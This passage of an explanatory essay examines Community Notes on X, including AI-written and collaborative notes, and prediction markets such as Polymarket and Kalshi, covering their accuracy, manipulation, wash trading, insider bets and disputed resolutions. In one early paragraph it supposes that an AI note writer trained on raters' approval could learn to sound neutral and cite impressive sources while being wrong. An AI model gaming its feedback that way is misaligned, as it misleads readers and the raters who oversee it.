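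Combining humans and AI on a single note has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and most people who rated a first draft did not return to rate the second.

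AI has therefore made notes easy to write, and human raters' attention is now the scarce resource. Raters also now influence how notes are written, because SpaceXAI trained its AI writer on what they had previously found helpful. This training rewards accuracy only as far as raters can recognize it. A model could learn to sound neutral and cite impressive sources while being wrong, and contributors with a few seconds for each note might not notice. Since a single system now writes about half of the public notes, its mistakes could also recur across thousands of posts, much like those of the central authorities Buterin criticizes.

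### One company's system

Anyone can check how X scores notes, because it publishes the scoring code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings. This makes it hard for the company to suppress a note secretly by altering its score. But X still decides who may contribute, where the threshold lies and what notes look like. To guard against coordinated rating, it also chooses people to ask for ratings, so the result depends partly on whom it asks. Open code lets outsiders detect many abuses of X's power but doesn't reduce that power.

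Princeton CITP's *Fact-checking or Community Notes?* recounts that in February 2025 Musk, X's owner, complained that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments and legacy media". People may have been gaming it, but Musk could also order a change to the rules if he disliked the notes. Users could see the change in the published code but would have no vote on it.

A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had cited the system's success on X when he announced that Meta would adopt it and drop professional fact-checking. Meta made the switch in the United States and now runs notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but excludes ads, reels, stories and some other content. Truong and colleagues report that Meta had collected about 15,000 notes within months of the March 2025 launch and published about 6% of them. TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar features.

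The other platforms copied Community Notes' bridging more readily than its openness. Truong and colleagues had to use X's code for their simulations because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithm. An outsider therefore couldn't repeat Buterin's audit on Facebook. Several companies running separate systems spread power more widely than one company, but most of their users have to trust that the systems are neutral.

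Dropping fact-checkers may also weaken the notes. Miller and colleagues cite Borenstein's finding that notes about already documented misinformation draw heavily on fact-checking sources. Researchers at Princeton CITP regard the two approaches as complementary. Fact-checkers can investigate a claim in depth, and the crowd can attach the result to posts in a form that people on both sides of a dispute accept. Buterin has looked to prediction markets as another complement that could respond faster than notes.

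Buterin suggests building notes into the browser so that they cover the whole internet. This would address the ownership objection, at least if several organizations could run the scoring on shared ratings, but it would make the shortage of raters much worse. X has a large pool of volunteers for a single site, and even there the AI writer skips posts that too few people will see for a note to collect ten ratings. Most web pages have far fewer readers than a note would need. A browser version would probably work best for widely shared articles and videos, with automatic warnings like those in crypto wallets covering obscure scam sites, which might have only a few hundred victims each.

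## Prediction markets: what they reveal and what they distort

Community Notes take about a day to appear on average, but a prediction market can respond to news within minutes because whoever corrects a mistaken price first makes the most money. Buterin was using such markets long before he wrote about d/acc. In *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024), he recalls supporting an early platform called Augur in 2015 and winning $58,000 on the 2020 US election. He also has a financial interest in the success of prediction markets. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) notes that he took part in a $45 million funding round for Polymarket. The two largest platforms are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange.

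### How a price becomes a probability

The standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it trades at 60 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 70% values the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying it. Someone who believes the chance is 50% can buy the opposite contract for 40 cents and expect the same gain. Buyers push the price up and doubters push it down until neither side wants to bet more. People then read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

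That reading is an approximation. A trader who stakes $10,000 moves the price more than one who stakes $10, so the price may differ from the average belief.

A prediction market's accuracy depends on three conditions. Some traders have to know more than the rest, or reason better. The market needs enough volume to reward them, since a trader who spots a 10-cent error but can buy only 200 contracts expects to make just $20. And traders have to trust the resolution, the decision about what happened. If they expect it to be wrong, they will bet on that decision instead of the event.

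### News before the dust settles

Buterin's 2023 essay counts prediction markets as info defense because they can show what news means "before the dust settles". His example was Polymarket's contract on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during the company's leadership fight. Rumors and negotiations changed by the hour, and few outsiders could tell which mattered, but the contract's price summarized the likely outcome.

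A reader could use that price without deciding whether Altman or the board was right, which suits info defense, a category defined by disagreement about who the attacker is. But the price couldn't show whether the board's complaints were true. A contract needs a question that someone can settle by a certain date, and many disputes about misinformation don't include one.

Bettors in prediction markets also lose money when they are confidently wrong, whereas a commentator can wrongly predict war every month and keep his audience. Buterin concedes that these markets are often flawed, but thinks influencers who make confident predictions are often worse.

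Asterisk magazine gives an example from June 2025, when President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear program. Many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. Bombers turned out to be on their way. This one success proves little, since the markets also gave a 42% chance of no strike.

### Info finance and AI traders

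In November 2024, just after the US election, Buterin proposed a broader idea called info finance. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) reproduces the main passages. The designer starts with "a fact that you want to know" and then builds a market to elicit it. Buterin describes such a market as three-sided, with bettors on both sides of the question and readers who use the resulting price for free.

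One application is the decision market, which compares two options before anyone chooses between them. Suppose a town wants to know whether plan A or plan B would lead to more bus journeys. One contract pays $1 if the town chooses A. A second pays according to the number of journeys if it chooses A and nothing otherwise, and a third does the same for B. If *P*(A) is the probability that the town chooses A and *V*(A) is the price of the second contract, then

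expected journeys if the town chooses A = *V*(A) / *P*(A)

If *V*(A) = 30 and *P*(A) = 0.6, the prices imply an expected 50 journeys under A, in the contract's units. If *V*(B) = 22 and *P*(B) = 0.4, they imply 55 under B. Plan B looks better even though its contract is cheaper. But if the town would choose B only when its finances were healthy, the higher figure might reflect those finances rather than the plan.

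Most such questions are too small to attract human experts. A skilled trader won't spend a day on research to win a few hundred dollars, and an obscure market has few naive bettors to win it from. Buterin expects AI traders to change this by making research so cheap that even a market with $10 of volume could produce a reasonably good answer. If the markets need subsidies, funding 10,000 questions at $10 each would cost $100,000.

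This would help info defense reach claims that large markets don't cover. But traders that run on the same few models would make the same mistakes, just as AI assistants would. Even with AI traders, someone still has to determine the answer to each of those 10,000 questions.

### How accurate the prices are

The best recent evidence comes from the 2024 election, when markets gave Trump a better chance than the leading polling models did. Critics blamed this on the traders being mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested that complaint with trading records that Kalshi supplied. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30.

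Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for the three polling models.

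Those figures are not decisive, because the national race had only one outcome. A constant 59% forecast for Trump would score 0.168 because he won, but it would have scored 0.348, worse than a 50% forecast, if he had lost. Kalshi also beat the polling models in the seven battleground states and in 19 Senate races, which is better evidence, although polling errors in different states tend to go the same way.

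The study found that people who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. So the price came mainly from a small group that seems to have traded for profit. Unlike Community Notes, a market can work without a balanced crowd if enough money is bet according to the evidence.

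The advantage disappeared in markets that drew little money. Kalshi's 24 House contracts drew less than $250,000 in total and scored worse than FiveThirtyEight's polling model (0.241 against 0.192, where lower is better).

Prices may also need correction even in busy markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so events priced at 70% tend to happen more than 70% of the time. Kalshi has done well on interest rates. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* cites a Federal Reserve working paper which found that Kalshi's markets pointed to the actual decision on the day before every Fed meeting since 2022. However, interest rates are an easy case for info defense because the central bank announces the answer and nobody disputes it.

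### Moving a price and faking a crowd

When people trust a market's price, others have a reason to manipulate it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such manipulation lasts by betting on 817 questions on Manifold, a site where traders use a virtual currency that they could donate to charity.

Manifold's software trades with users from a reserve of *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares. It prices "yes" at *n*/(*n* + *y*) and keeps the product *yn* constant in each trade. With 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. Spending about 10.6 units on "yes" leaves roughly 110.6 "no" shares and 90.5 "yes" shares, which raises the price to 55%. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same price change costs ten times as much.

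The researchers randomly pushed some prices up by 5 percentage points, pushed others down by 5 and left a control group alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders partly learn from the price itself, so a false price can persuade people who might have corrected it. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, as were those whose question also appeared on another forecasting site. The experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units (about $2 at the donation rate) to move. It is therefore strong evidence about tiny markets, including the kind Buterin wants AI to trade in, but weak evidence about markets on a presidential election.

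Volume can mislead too, since people treat a busy market as a reliable one. In wash trading, someone buys and sells without taking a net position, usually by trading between accounts under common control. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for clusters of Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with one another. They estimated that wash trading peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) reports their estimate for the platform's whole history as about a quarter of volume.

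The method can misclassify some legitimate strategies as wash trading, and the researchers told Fortune (2025) that their figures were estimates. TokenPost reported that most of the suspicious accounts made no real profit, which suggests that their owners hoped to earn a future Polymarket token by looking active. These accounts may not have moved prices, but they made it look as if more people were trading than really were.

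### Insiders

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike by that date. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. A contract bought at that price returned nearly six times its cost.

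The same researchers found more than 210,000 suspicious bets in two years of Polymarket contracts. Mitts told Columbia Law School that almost 70% of them won, for an estimated profit of $143 million. A high win rate doesn't prove that any one bettor had secret information, since a search for suspicious bets will also pick up some skilled or lucky ones. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) used a different method and found a similar pattern. Longshot bets on military events won 52% of the time, though longshots should usually lose.

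Some defenders of prediction markets welcome insiders. Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, calls their betting "ethically repulsive" but says it gives markets an advantage over other forecasts, because the people who will make something happen know the most about it. That is correct for a single trade, if the reader only wants an accurate price.

The longer-run effect may be the opposite. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* applies the economist George Akerlof's theory of markets for "lemons", in which buyers withdraw because sellers know much more than they do. Traders who expect to face insiders demand better prices or leave, so the market has less money to reward honest research. Insiders also have a strong incentive to wait until the last moment, and a warning that began 71 minutes before the news gave the public little protection.

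### When bettors can change the answer

A bettor who can influence an event or how it is reported can win without forecasting it. In November 2025, someone altered the Institute for the Study of War's online map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket users were betting on the town's capture, and the contract relied on that map. The institute removed the change and called it unauthorized. The timing suggests that a bettor was involved but doesn't prove it. Whatever the motive, the change put false information about the war in a source that journalists also use.

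Writing on X in December 2025, Buterin defended prediction markets against the worry that people could profit by causing the harm they bet on. According to the crypto exchange MEXC, he accepted that a politician with a "cause disaster" button could bet on the disaster and press it, but replied that stock markets create the same temptation with far more money. He also argued that small markets on large events give individuals no dangerous incentive.

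The size of the market matters less than how the possible profit compares with what it would take to change the outcome. No ordinary gambler could start a war to win $1.2 million, but editing a map or changing a speech is much easier. In Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers discusses a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on words he was scrolling onto the president's screen. Wolfers does not accuse him of changing the text, but the operator was well placed to do so.

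Some prediction markets are large. Quartz reported that people traded over $529 million in Polymarket contracts on the timing of US strikes on Iran and the fate of its supreme leader. Buterin's comparison with stock markets is fair for events of that size, but stock prices, unlike some prediction market payouts, rarely depend on one line of a map or one word in a speech.

### Who decides what happened

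Polymarket refers disputed resolutions to holders of a crypto token called UMA, who vote on the answer. This keeps the company from ruling on its own contracts, but it lets the token holders decide what counts as true for everyone with money at stake.

In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April resolved to "yes", although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Bettors accused a large token holder of swinging the vote that decided the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused refunds on the grounds that the market had not failed.

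That reply treats correct procedure as enough. It may satisfy a gambler who accepted the rules, but it doesn't help a reader who took the price as information about Ukraine. An anonymous commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten claimed that a few people hold most of the voting power and that buying control would cost far less than the bets at stake. Such an attack would be profitable if a wrong answer won the attacker more than control cost, ignoring any later fall in the token's value. Higher betting volume makes a price harder to move, but it also makes corrupting the resolution more tempting because there is more to win.

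Buterin accepts that info finance has to begin with a source of truth that people trust. AMBCrypto reports that, when discussing how to govern AI systems, he favored a human jury whose members use AI models for help. A new jury for each dispute would be harder to bribe in advance than a fixed group of token holders. But juries would be expensive for millions of small questions, and jurors could still disagree about the contested facts that info defense is meant to address.

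### From defense to hedging

In December 2025, Buterin still described prediction markets as a remedy for extreme opinions on emotional subjects. He said he had sometimes read a frightening headline, checked Polymarket and felt calmer. He also thought prediction markets were healthier than ordinary markets, because prices capped at $1 leave less room for speculative mania.

Two months later, he warned that the platforms were converging on sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which excite people but give society little information. *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* (Capozzalo and Omelchenko, 2026) reports that Polymarket had just introduced markets on five-minute price moves. That July, Wolfers, who had once argued for freeing prediction markets from restrictions, estimated that about 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket was on sports.

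Buterin explained that informed traders can profit only if someone else loses. He saw nothing inherently wrong with taking money from people with bad opinions, but a platform that depends on them has a reason to seek them out and encourage them. Capozzalo and Omelchenko cite a study in which roughly 70% of Polymarket traders lost money. Polymarket promotes its prices as a guide to the truth, but it attracted customers through paid influencers who faked winning bets in their videos, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation discussed in Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026).

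Buterin proposed replacing gamblers with hedgers, who knowingly accept a small expected loss to reduce a risk. Suppose a tenant pays $1,000 a month and faces a 20% chance that her rent will rise by $200. She buys 200 contracts at 21 cents each, and each pays $1 if the rent rises. They cost $42 and return $40 on average, so the other side expects to earn $2. But she pays a total of $1,042 whether or not the rent goes up.

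In Buterin's full version, markets would track price indices for every major category of goods and services in each region. An AI model on the user's device would study her spending and assemble a basket of contracts to cover a chosen number of days of expenses. Because money tied up in a contract usually earns no interest, Buterin wants the contracts denominated in assets that do earn a return. People could then hold investments for growth and these baskets for stability, without needing dollar-backed cryptocurrencies. Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling* treats replacing those cryptocurrencies as his ulterior motive.

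Hedging would give both sides a sensible reason to trade, which addresses Buterin's complaint about gamblers. It would do less for info defense. Regional price forecasts would be useful, but few people need protection from lies about next month's grocery prices, and hedgers would have little reason to fund a market on a disputed news report. Whoever calculated the price indices would also decide the payouts.

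Buterin still supported some platforms. In September 2026, he welcomed the decision by Trueo, a smaller one, to move to Ethereum's main network from Base, a cheaper network developed by the crypto company Coinbase. The Block's *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum* (2026) quotes him praising Trueo as ethical, committed to decentralization and "not corposlop", his word for polished corporate products that exploit their users. Trueo says it is building a more impartial way to resolve disputes. Dispute resolution is the right problem to work on, but Buterin was endorsing the project's intentions, and as Ethereum's co-founder he had his own reasons to be pleased by the move.
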